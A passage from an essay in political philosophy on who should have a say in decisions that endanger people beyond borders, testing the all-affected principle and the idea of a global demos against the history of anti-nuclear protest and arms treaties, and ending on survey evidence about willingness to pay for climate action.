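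This reasoning only partly fits people who share a danger. The plating factory affects the rice farmers seriously, since it could damage their kidneys, but their relationship with it concerns only one subject. The chapter allows for this by suggesting that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide subjects between levels of government.

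It is hard to say whom a decision affects before anyone has made it. Suppose the first country votes on whether the factory should empty its waste into the river or bury it in a sealed pit, which would harm nobody. The decision poisons the farmers only if the river option wins, and that may depend on whether they vote. Goodin avoids this circle by giving a vote to everyone who might be affected by "any possible outcome of any possible question". Almost any question could appear on a ballot, so virtually everyone in the world would be entitled to vote on everything.

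This version of the principle supports the conclusion too easily. If everyone may vote on everything, humanity is entitled to decide about the danger, but it is just as entitled to decide about the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, so the danger plays no part in the argument. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then can't find the right boundaries, which was its original purpose. An argument from danger needs a narrower version, perhaps one that counts only outcomes with a realistic chance of happening. Somebody would have to judge before the vote which outcomes are realistic, and the factory's owner and the toxicologist would probably disagree.

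The people a decision affects may also have very unequal stakes in it. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several ways of weighting votes. One would give people more votes on a decision if it affects them more than others, so a farmer with failing kidneys would get more votes than a shopper who pays slightly more for taps. Another, which they take from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. The farmer could then use most of hers on the discharge and ignore the freight rates.

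### The rejected suitors

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a counterexample to the all-affected principle in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer may affect their lives more than any election, but hardly anyone thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Nozick argues that the decision is hers to make, and that other people have no right to a say in what someone else has a right to decide.

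The factory's owner might try the same argument, since the factory is his. But the suitors lose only something they had no right to, while the chromium damages the farmers' bodies. Nozick believed that people's only rights are those against such things as force and fraud, plus any they specially acquire. He could presumably agree that the farmers have a right not to be poisoned, and that a deadlier poison would strengthen that right, but still deny that any amount of harm gives them a right to vote on the factory.

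"Proximity Principle, Adieu" suggests a way round the counterexample. The all-affected principle identifies who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting, and a separate principle of limited government protects a private realm, which would presumably include marriage. This is a good reply, but it makes the second premise conditional, so that those affected by a decision should have a say in it only if people ought to make that sort of decision together. A decision that endangers the whole world seems a strong candidate, because it is hard to see how anyone could have a private right to make it, though this still needs to be argued in each case.

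*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) rejects three reasons for giving affected people a right to be included, namely that inclusion protects their interests, lets them govern themselves or increases welfare. The first is easy to doubt in the river case, where an honest court might protect a farmer much better than one vote among 11 million. The article then proposes two other reasons. One of them, which concerns equal relations, seems more promising because part of the farmers' complaint may be that the first country treats them as people it doesn't need to consult.

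### Being subject to a rule

The main rival principle, which would give a say to everyone subject to a decision, rests on a concern for personal autonomy. The American political theorist Sarah Song (2012) discusses a version she calls the coercion principle in *The boundary problem in democratic theory: why the demos should be bounded by the state*. Under this principle, a state that coerces people turns them into instruments of its will, so it owes them a justification. The democratic version also requires the state to give them a part in making its laws.

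This principle may extend electorates beyond borders, because states commonly claim a right to prosecute people who forge their currency or plan terrorist attacks, wherever those people live. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls also coerce foreigners, who are therefore owed a say in them. These implications are odd if the concern is danger. A forger on another continent could have a claim to a say in a country's counterfeiting law, while a farmer abroad who drinks water polluted with chromium by a factory in that country has no claim to a say in the factory's permit.

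In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) see serious difficulties in even the most credible account they can find of what it means to be subject to the law. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. This makes sense, since binding people by law is one way of affecting them, and there are others, such as poisoning their water.

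Someone who rejects this suggestion and thinks that only subjection to a common rule gives people a claim to control has to give up the argument from danger, because a danger, however terrible, does not subject people to a common rule. A world authority with power over everyone would, and humanity would have a claim to control it, but only once it existed.

### Protection, a hearing or a vote

People can have a say in a decision without forming a demos. A farmer might be owed a right to clean water that she can enforce in court, a hearing before the ministry grants a permit, or a vote. Only a vote that the ministry had to accept would make her a co-ruler.

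Song describes several arrangements that fall short of full co-rule. States can sign treaties that limit the harm they do to outsiders. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter has proposed that two neighbouring states give each other seats in their parliaments, with a right to speak and perhaps to vote on certain issues. Miller would let foreign representatives address a legislature without voting in it. A randomly chosen group of citizens from the countries concerned could meet and recommend a policy. Song admits that powerful states might treat foreign representatives as tokens.

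A hearing leaves the decision with the first country, which could listen politely to the farmers and then set a high limit for chromium. But a vote isn't always better than these alternatives. If the limit requires a treaty, the farmers' government can refuse to sign a bad one, whereas upstream voters might outnumber the farmers in a joint referendum. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* calls the boundary problem "an analytical distraction" in thinking about global reform. People who want cleaner water can support a treaty without first agreeing on who forms a demos.

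### What a demos has to be able to do

Even if everyone is entitled to a vote, the voters may be unable to decide anything as a group. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) argue that theorists have focused too much on who belongs to a demos and too little on what it must be able to do. They define a demos as a set of people, picked out by the right membership rule, who could be democratically organised to act like a state. Such a group would have something like its own preferences and beliefs and would act on them. People who happen to share a subway carriage don't normally form such a group.

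The state-like body doesn't have to exist yet, but it has to be feasible. List and Koenig-Archibugi think Iraq's population was too divided to meet this condition just after the American invasion of 2003, and that Europe's population is closer to meeting it than it was a century ago. They admit that people can reasonably disagree about what is feasible. This is a weakness, because an optimist can always imagine institutions that would make a divided population capable of acting together.

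They suggest two practical requirements. The group's preferences must be coherent enough to guide a decision, and its members must be cohesive enough to carry it out. Their example is the International Criminal Court, which governments negotiated in the 1990s. They partly inferred the rankings below from the arguments governments made.

| Governments | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
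|---|---|---|---|
| Those wanting an independent court | Strong, independent court | Court under the UN Security Council | Weak court or none |
| Those afraid for their sovereignty | Weak court or none | Strong, independent court | Court under the UN Security Council |
| Those wanting Security Council control | Court under the UN Security Council | Weak court or none | Strong, independent court |

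If any two of these groups could outvote the third, different majorities would prefer a strong court to a Security Council court, a Security Council court to a weak one, and a weak court to a strong one. These preferences form a cycle, so there is no answer to what the whole group wants.

The circle would disappear if one group grew to more than half, since its ranking would always win. But the governments would be just as divided as before. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore look for "meta-agreement", or agreement about what is at issue. For example, people might all see the choice as one between more and less independence for the court. If everyone can place the options on the same line, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences can't form a circle. The economist Duncan Black proved this, and also that the middle voter's favourite then can't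 lose to any other option.

One measure of cohesion is the largest share of members whose preferences fit on one line. If the three groups of governments are equal in size, and any two fit on one line together but all three don't, the score is two-thirds. Discussion can raise the score by changing how people see the choice.

In July 1998, 120 governments voted for a fairly strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute much of this convergence to years of discussion involving a coalition that grew to more than 800 organisations. Campaigners gave small delegations legal advice and translated documents for them. The definition doesn't require the same people to agree about anything else, so humanity could be a demos for prosecuting atrocities but not for pensions.

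The case is weaker evidence about humanity than about governments, because List and Koenig-Archibugi use governments' positions as an indicator of public opinion, and they call it an imperfect one. The negotiations show that many governments came to want the same thing. But a government that lost the vote could decline to join the court, so the case doesn't show that the losers in a global vote would obey the winners.

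### Song on solidarity

Song thinks this sort of obedience depends on solidarity, by which she means giving other people's interests some weight for their own sake. People who give way in a discussion today trust others to give way in future. Solidarity also makes richer people willing to pay for programmes that help poorer people, who otherwise have less time and money for politics. She argues that states are the main places where people have built such trust, so democracy should normally stay within their borders.

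Song was arguing mainly against the all-affected and coercion principles, but her point about giving way raises a serious problem for a single-issue demos. In an ordinary country, a farmer who loses on freight rates may win on schools. A narrow remit makes a global demos easier to imagine, but a global body that dealt with only one danger would give losers far fewer chances to make up for a defeat, which would make it harder for them to be patient.

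Her objection about stability is weaker against such a body. If each decision had its own set of voters, representatives wouldn't know whom they answered to, and people would spend much of their time fighting over who should vote. But a permanent world body that dealt with a single danger would have roughly the same voters every time.

A country's size also matters for turnout. Song reports that turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but the main difference is between these countries and all others, so the finding is little evidence of whether a world electorate would have lower turnout than India's.

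In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini distinguishes four ways of understanding the claim that there can't be a global democracy without a global demos, and concludes that none of them defeats the ideal of global democracy. Even if that is right, Song may still have identified a large practical obstacle. Its size depends on the danger, because some decisions burden the losing side much more than others do.

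### Four dangers

Suppose an asteroid is going to kill everyone in five years. Nobody caused it, so there is no harmful activity to control, but the decision about how to respond affects everyone. Since nearly everyone wants to survive, a vote on whether to act would settle very little. People would mainly need good engineers and a fair way to share the cost.

A smaller asteroid creates a harder problem. Suppose it will certainly kill the 10 million people of one country, who can't be moved in time. A rocket could push it away, but with a 10 per cent chance that it would land on another country and kill 50 million. Launching the rocket reduces the expected number of deaths from 10 million to 5 million. If the two countries vote as one body and everyone votes for their own safety, the launch loses by 50 million to 10 million. The people in danger would do better under a general rule that the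 whole world had adopted before anyone knew where an asteroid would fall. The case for treating humanity as a demos is therefore stronger when it chooses the rule than when it decides about a particular asteroid.

**A polluter whose victims live elsewhere.** If the plating factory can cheaply remove all the chromium, the farmers need protection more than a share in government. List and Koenig-Archibugi call such protection an externality-limiting strategy, because it reduces the effects on outsiders, and contrast it with identity-expanding strategies, which encourage people to see themselves as one group. Suppose instead that filters remove only 90 per cent of the chromium and the factory makes hospital equipment that all three countries need. A "do no harm" rule can't determine how much chromium is acceptable, so the case for deciding jointly is stronger. Even then, the demos would include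 only the people of the river basin.

**Two armed rivals.** Two countries threaten each other with weapons that would also kill their neighbours. Each rival would most like the other to disarm alone, but would rather both disarm than neither. The neighbours want both to disarm. If the three groups are the same size, joint disarmament beats every alternative in a majority vote, and everyone prefers it to the existing situation. The preferences are coherent, but neither rival will disarm unless it trusts the other to do the same or somebody can force them both. The neighbours seem entitled to more than a chance to be heard, since they face death in a quarrel they didn't start, but a vote would not give them the inspectors they need. A treaty between the rivals could protect the neighbours without making them co-rulers.

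A company wants to release a microbe that would make crops grow faster. The release has a 99 per cent chance of making everyone in the world £1,000 a year better off, and a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world's harvests. The gain would triple the income of someone who lives on £500 a year, but add only 2 per cent to an income of £50,000. Sensible people could easily disagree about whether to take the risk.

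In *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, Bengtson (2021) asks whether being affected for the better counts the same as being affected for the worse. Everyone could starve if the microbe is released, so everyone has a claim to a say in the release even if only harms count. The question matters more if a government proposes to ban the microbe. A ban would leave poor people as poor as they are now, so their claim to a say in it may depend on whether losing a possible benefit counts as being affected.

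Of the four cases, this one is the best argument for ruling together. A right not to be exposed to the risk would let any one person veto the release, while a right to release the microbe would let the company put everybody's food at risk. Nobody can opt out, and a treaty would still have to settle how much risk is acceptable. People might agree on how to order the options along a single line, from a ban through a trial on an island to a full release. But if half think the chance of disaster is one in a hundred and the other half think it is one in a billion, they would still have to decide whose estimate to use. If the majority voted for release and the harvests failed, nobody could compensate the people who had voted against it.

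## Nuclear weapons as a test

Since 1945, a few governments have taken a risk with everyone's lives without asking them, much like the risk in the imaginary case of the microbe. In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, the American historian Lawrence Wittner (2013) counts three great waves of protest against the bomb, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s, each larger than the one before. A later campaign relied much less on mass protest but produced a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether.

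### One world or none

Some of the scientists who had built the bomb were among the first to campaign for international control of atomic energy, warning that the choice was "One World or None". Organisations appeared in many countries calling for a world government and for states to give up the power to make war. Pacifists and some large churches condemned the killing of civilians, and Japanese survivors began to hold anti-nuclear gatherings. In these same months, Dewey noticed that dealings between nations were starting to resemble those of a public.

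The campaigners seemed to get quick results. President Truman had called the bomb "the greatest thing in history" and had no plans to limit it, yet in 1946 his government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Wittner attributes the change to intense public pressure. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

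The movement had a narrow base. The United World Federalists, the main American group, had fewer than 50,000 members in 1949, about one American in 3,000. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. The sociologist David Meyer writes that broad concern lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. People outside Japan could imagine the danger but had not experienced it themselves.

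### A fishing boat and a petition

Early on 1 March 1954, the Japanese tuna boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 was about 160 kilometres from Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb there, about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive ash fell on the boat's 23 crewmen and on people living in the islands, according to The Japan Times article *Nuclear tragedy in the Pacific* (2009). The boat returned to its home port thirteen days later, and crewman Aikichi Kuboyama died on 23 September, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2025).

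The catch was contaminated too, and because tuna was an everyday food, a test in the middle of the Pacific had reached people's kitchens. Inspectors with Geiger counters could show that a particular fish was radioactive, and everybody knew which government had exploded the bomb. A poll found that only 2 per cent of Japanese people approved of nuclear testing unconditionally, according to an article in the Asia-Pacific Journal.

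Petitions to ban hydrogen bombs spread across Japan that spring. The journalist Kyosuke Mizukawa, in *Fundraising campaign "with everyone's support"*, reports more than 20 million signatures by December. The final count was 32.59 million, more than a third of the population. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* says the campaign had reached only 20 million by the end of 1955, which seems inconsistent with Mizukawa's figure for a year earlier.

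Accounts differ on whether housewives in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, started the signature drive by themselves, as the popular story has it. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the people who collected the signatures "were not part of an organized movement". But some of the housewives had already been meeting for six months at a community centre with its part-time director, Kaoru Yasui, to read about social questions, including the causes of war. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima* calls the Suginami story "historical lore". It denies that the drive began there or was spontaneous, and points to people who had collected signatures during the American occupation for the Stockholm Appeal, an earlier petition against atomic weapons.

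The public that formed in response to the fallout therefore built on reading groups, local politicians and experienced petitioners who were already prepared to act. The contaminated fish gave them an audience of tens of millions. In August 1955 the campaigners held a world conference in Hiroshima, where they could cite 600 million signatures worldwide. That figure is poor evidence of what people thought, since communist governments promoted such petitions and it was unwise for their citizens to refuse.

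The Marshall Islanders had much less influence, although the ash had fallen on their homes. In April 1954 they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The United States administered the islands on the UN's behalf and kept testing there until 1958.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

Most people exposed to fallout lived far from any test site and felt nothing, but scientists could trace one of its ingredients, strontium-90, from the explosion into people's bodies. Strontium-90 forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Wind carries it and rain washes it onto pasture, where cows eat it with the grass. Children then drink it in milk, and their bodies build it into bones and teeth because it behaves chemically like calcium.

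Teeth were especially useful because children shed them and because a tooth keeps much of the strontium it absorbed while forming. Researchers who know when and where a child was born can estimate when and where the exposure happened. The Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens, asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, with help from schools, churches, libraries and dental offices. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) put the total at 320,000 teeth, while The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) puts it at more than 250,000.

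Louise Zibold Reiss organised scores of women volunteers, who arranged "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a counter shielded by two 250-pound steel plates from the hull of a First World War battleship. Steel made before 1945 contains no fallout that could disturb the reading. The federal Public Health Service paid for much of this work, so one part of the American government was funding the measurement of fallout that another part had released.

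The best-known result is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* says that the survey's findings went to President Kennedy and the Senate and led to the test ban treaty of 1963. The fifty-fold figure can't have been among those findings, because children start losing their baby teeth at about six and nobody could have measured the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade. Kennedy and the senators must have relied on smaller increases among children born in the 1950s.

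Even so, the survey linked the strontium-90 in a Missouri child to bomb tests, while the poisoned river's doctors could not make such a link because kidney disease has many causes. Strontium-90 hardly exists in nature, and in the 1950s nearly all of it in milk came from bomb tests. The survey couldn't identify which government was responsible, since Soviet and American bombs produce the same strontium. But only a handful of governments were testing, and the remedy was the same for all of them.

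The teeth showed that people had been exposed to fallout, but not that it had made them ill. As with the kidney patients on the river, no doctor could have said which cases of leukaemia, if any, came from fallout. People could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the risk mattered. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi argues that fallout became unacceptable through a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the science was, how much harm people should tolerate and what governments should do about it. The nuclear powers often suppressed what they knew, according to New Books Network's *Toshihiro Higuchi, "Political Fallout"*.

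The baby teeth were politically important, even if they didn't decide the treaty, because parents and dentists had produced evidence that the weapons laboratories didn't control. Researchers in Czechoslovakia and elsewhere were measuring baby teeth too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St. Louis, presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The governments had signed it by then, so his testimony could have helped only with ratification.

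### The treaty of 1963

The movement for a test ban was large and international. In the spring of 1962, about 200,000 people joined 44 Easter marches in 13 countries. British marches to or from the weapons centre at Aldermaston drew up to 150,000 people. Early in 1963, Italians supported abolishing nuclear weapons by 96 to 1, and the French by 48 to 1. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein.

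The American, Soviet and British governments stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States resumed atmospheric tests the following April. President Kennedy then asked Norman Cousins, co-chair of the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, to persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he sincerely wanted a ban. Cousins travelled between the two men and helped write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

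Underground tests remained legal, largely because they were hard to identify. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect, but an underground one may look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Russians would allow only three. The governments gave up the tests that poisoned milk and could be detected from a distance, but their weapons laboratories kept testing underground. Alvarez and Mangano conclude that the treaty did not slow the build-up of weapons, though they regard it as the first global environmental agreement to stem the poisoning of the planet.

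Protest declined dramatically over the next few years, though not necessarily because people had cared only about the fallout. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer asked why Americans lost interest. He doubted the most reassuring answer, that the danger had diminished, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*. Governments had signed treaties, but they were also building more weapons.

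In 1964, the year after the treaty, half a million people took part in marches in 20 countries, more than twice as many as in 1962, which doesn't fit a sudden loss of interest. Wittner dates the decline from the mid-1960s and gives several reasons: activists were exhausted, the treaty and better relations with Moscow persuaded many people that the crisis was over, and the Vietnam War gave protesters something more urgent to oppose.

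France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, which provides a rough natural experiment. French fallout drifted over the South Pacific, where protest grew, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. The next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. This suggests that fallout sustained protest where people were still exposed to it. But the largest protests came in the 1980s, when hardly anyone was testing above ground, so people can organise against the bomb without fallout. In the 1960s, protest probably declined partly because moving the tests underground removed the part of the danger that parents could measure, and partly because of the other causes.

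### The freeze and the Euromissiles

In the late 1970s NATO planned to put American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, opposite new Soviet SS-20 missiles. President Reagan then took office with advisers who talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. In the United States, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg had proposed a "freeze", under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In Europe, the historian E. P. Thompson and others launched an appeal to rid both Eastern and Western Europe of nuclear weapons.

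Wittner reports that nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and about five million joined demonstrations around the world in the autumn of 1983. In polls, between 70 and 80 per cent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and it won majorities in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot in 1982. An American and a Soviet cardiologist founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which soon had affiliates in 41 countries representing 135,000 doctors. Independent groups also appeared in East Germany, Hungary and the Soviet Union, although their members risked prison.

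Support for the freeze was wide but often not very deep. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan carried 49 of the 50 states, so many people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze evidently voted for a man who opposed one. The protests also didn't stop the Euromissiles from arriving in late 1983.

In 1981, however, Reagan had offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union removed all its SS-20s. NATO officials expected Moscow to refuse this "zero option". At a discussion described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the retired American arms negotiator Stan Riveles called the offer a ploy to win public support for the missiles. Wittner largely agrees about the motive. But in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted, and Reagan's government could hardly reject its own proposal. The two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated all their land-based intermediate-range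 missiles. The protests help to explain why Reagan made the offer, but the treaty also depended on a change of Soviet leader.

### Who restrained the governments

Wittner argues that popular protest both restrained the arms race and prevented nuclear war. He relies heavily on what officials said in private or in memoirs. In 1957 President Eisenhower told weapons scientists that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that the test ban "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Remarks like these are better evidence than speeches because the officials who made them had mostly disliked the protesters' demands.

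Supporters of deterrence say that governments held back from using nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation. According to New Politics, some have suggested, only half in jest, that the bomb should get the Nobel Peace Prize. Fear of retaliation seems the simplest explanation of why the superpowers did not attack each other. But it doesn't explain why the United States lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Bundy said the United States held back because of the public reaction a nuclear attack would provoke, not because it feared a Soviet or Chinese response. Wittner is persuasive on this point, although hydrogen bombs are also poorly suited to fighting guerrillas in a forest.

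State interest explains more of the 1963 treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to war over Cuba and wanted to ease tensions. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would make it harder for China to build a bomb, and the United States could keep improving its own weapons underground. He might have signed for these reasons even if nobody had marched. But they don't explain why, after the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere, he had hesitated for months before doing the same. His secretary of state had warned of a "serious political reaction".

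The timing is a bigger problem for Wittner's broader claim. He finds that governments accepted restraint when protest was strong, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972 came during what he describes as a slump in the movement. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and about 17,000 in 2013, and much of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when the movement was shrinking. The collapse of the Soviet Union seems a more obvious cause than protest, though one could argue that governments were still carrying out commitments they had made under pressure.

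David Patterson, a former editor of the US government's published diplomatic records, told the Wilson Center meeting that the movement was one of several important influences on leaders who were mostly pragmatic. Riveles did not recognise the beleaguered officials in Wittner's book, and added that officials were also shaping public opinion. These assessments seem about right. Protest made certain policies politically difficult, above all open-air testing, but left governments a good deal of freedom to find alternatives that provoked less opposition.

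### Fear of the enemy's bomb

An American who feared nuclear war in 1950 could want fewer bombs in the world or more bombs in American hands. The second wish required no trust in Russians, and a national government could satisfy it. Wittner, in *The Forgotten Element in Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, says that the great powers made the bomb part of traditional international conflict when they should have rebuilt relations between states around the danger. People who trace the threat to a foreign government will turn to their own for protection, so seeing a common danger can strengthen the national loyalties that a wider public would have to overcome.

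The bomb was also a matter of pride. In 1946 Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on top, after an American counterpart talked down to him. That year Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear information, even with the British, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

Secrecy gave governments control over the facts a public would need. The officials who knew most about fallout often worked for the agencies that produced it and could not publish what they knew. According to the Appendix, by the late 1950s any scientist who questioned American tests risked the fate of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the bomb laboratory, whom officials later shut out of government work as a suspected Communist sympathiser. Governments have good reason to keep bomb designs secret, but that does not justify hiding how much fallout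 is in milk.

The Soviet government made such suspicions easier to spread. According to civilresistance.info's *Lawrence S. Wittner*, many of the protests before 1953 were Soviet initiatives under the World Peace Council, which also ran the Stockholm Appeal. Western officials could then treat independent campaigners as Moscow's agents or dupes. The Cold War also divided campaigners. Japan's main anti-nuclear organisation split in the 1960s, partly over whether to condemn Soviet tests as firmly as American ones.

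Fallout was a partial exception because blaming foreigners could not solve the problem. A mother in St. Louis who worried about strontium from Nevada was objecting to her own government's bombs, and more American weapons would not make her child's milk safer.

### A ban without the owners

Campaigners for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons saw that nuclear-armed states were not going to ban their own weapons, so they set out to get the other states to ban them first. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of hundreds of organisations, worked with governments including Austria, Mexico and South Africa. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, they concentrated on what a nuclear explosion does to people and how no country could cope with the wounded. Survivors of the atomic bombings and of nuclear tests gave evidence.

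In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also requires members to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear powers once tested their bombs, are trying to set up an international trust fund for this work. Kazakhstan estimates that Soviet tests exposed more than 1.3 million people on its territory to fallout.

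The treaty had 75 members when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend. The Russian newspaper Kommersant noted drily that no signatory was breaking the ban (*Чего с них ДЗЯть-то*, 2026). The treaty's scientific advisers counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide. They expected an increase, or thought one possible, in every nuclear-armed state except Israel.

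Supporters hope that the ban will make the weapons shameful, as happened with chemical weapons. That may take decades, so five years of growing arsenals don't prove them wrong. But some governments have drawn the opposite lesson from recent wars. The United States attacked Iran and Venezuela, neither of which had the bomb, and Kommersant reports a surge of interest in nuclear weapons as the only effective protection against attack.

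Older agreements were failing at the same time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep to the limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and China refused to join while its arsenal was so much smaller. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

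The NPT, which nearly every state has joined, fared little better. Its members met for four weeks in April and May 2026 and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

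The conference adopts documents by consensus, so a single government can block one that all the others accept. The United States did this in 2015 and Russia in 2022. Hoping to avoid another failure, negotiators had already cut the direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. Shifting the focus might produce a document, but perhaps one that leaves out whatever frightens the conference's members most.

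### The five conditions

| Condition | 1945–49 | Fallout, 1954–63 | Early 1980s | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious indirect consequences | Feared, but already suffered only by a few | Present: radioactive fish and milk | A feared war | A feared war, and lasting harm from old tests |
| Perception | Strong but brief | Widespread | Very widespread | Widespread in polls, with little public attention |
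| Tracing to the source | People disagreed whether it was the bomb or the enemy | Clear for exposure, unclear for individual illnesses | The same disagreement, though many blamed both superpowers | Clear: nine governments |
| Communication among the affected | Good among scientists, poor between the blocs | Petitions, marches and scientific meetings | Good in the West, dangerous in the East | Good among diplomats, campaigners and survivors |
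| Agencies able to act | None: the Baruch Plan failed | National governments, for tests above ground | National governments, for one class of missile | Regular meetings and a planned fund, with no power over the nine |

The fallout protests came closest to meeting all five conditions. Unlike the other campaigns, they concerned a harm that people could measure while it was still small enough to survive. People could also check later whether the treaty had worked by measuring the strontium in milk. Nobody can check the danger of nuclear war this way, because a year without one could mean that the danger is tiny or that the world was lucky.

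Even in 1963, people in Japan and Missouri had no officials in common. They depended on three governments, which could stop the fallout without giving up their weapons or giving foreigners any say over them. The prohibition treaty has its own meetings and rules, but it binds only states that have agreed to do without nuclear weapons. A poll in 21 countries in December 2008 found that majorities in 20 of them, ranging from 62 to 93 per cent, favoured an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner reports that 77 per cent of Americans were in favour. The respondents had no common body that could negotiate such an agreement, and most of their governments had no warheads to give up.

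## Climate change as a test

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, but nearly every government controls some greenhouse gas emissions. Since 1995, nearly all governments have met almost every year to negotiate about these emissions. A global public could therefore take its demands to these negotiations, though many of those demands would be on its own members.

### What people say they would pay

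The economist Peter Andre and three colleagues added four questions to the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll for the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Interviewers spoke to 129,902 randomly chosen people in 125 countries, usually about 1,000 in each, by telephone or face to face. They asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, whether people in their country should try to fight it, and whether their government should do more. They also asked each person to guess how many out of 100 fellow citizens would give the 1 per cent.

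Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give it, and another 6 per cent would give less. In 114 of the 125 countries, more than half were willing to pay the full amount. About 86 per cent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

Survey respondents can easily promise money because they don't have to hand it over. The economists had tested such promises in the United States, where people who said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than other people did. The answers are therefore some guide to behaviour, but they don't show that people would pay every month for years. Willingness also seems to depend on how people would have to pay. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, report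 that only 29 per cent of people very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels and 22 per cent higher taxes on foods such as beef, while 82 per cent strongly supported protecting forests and land.

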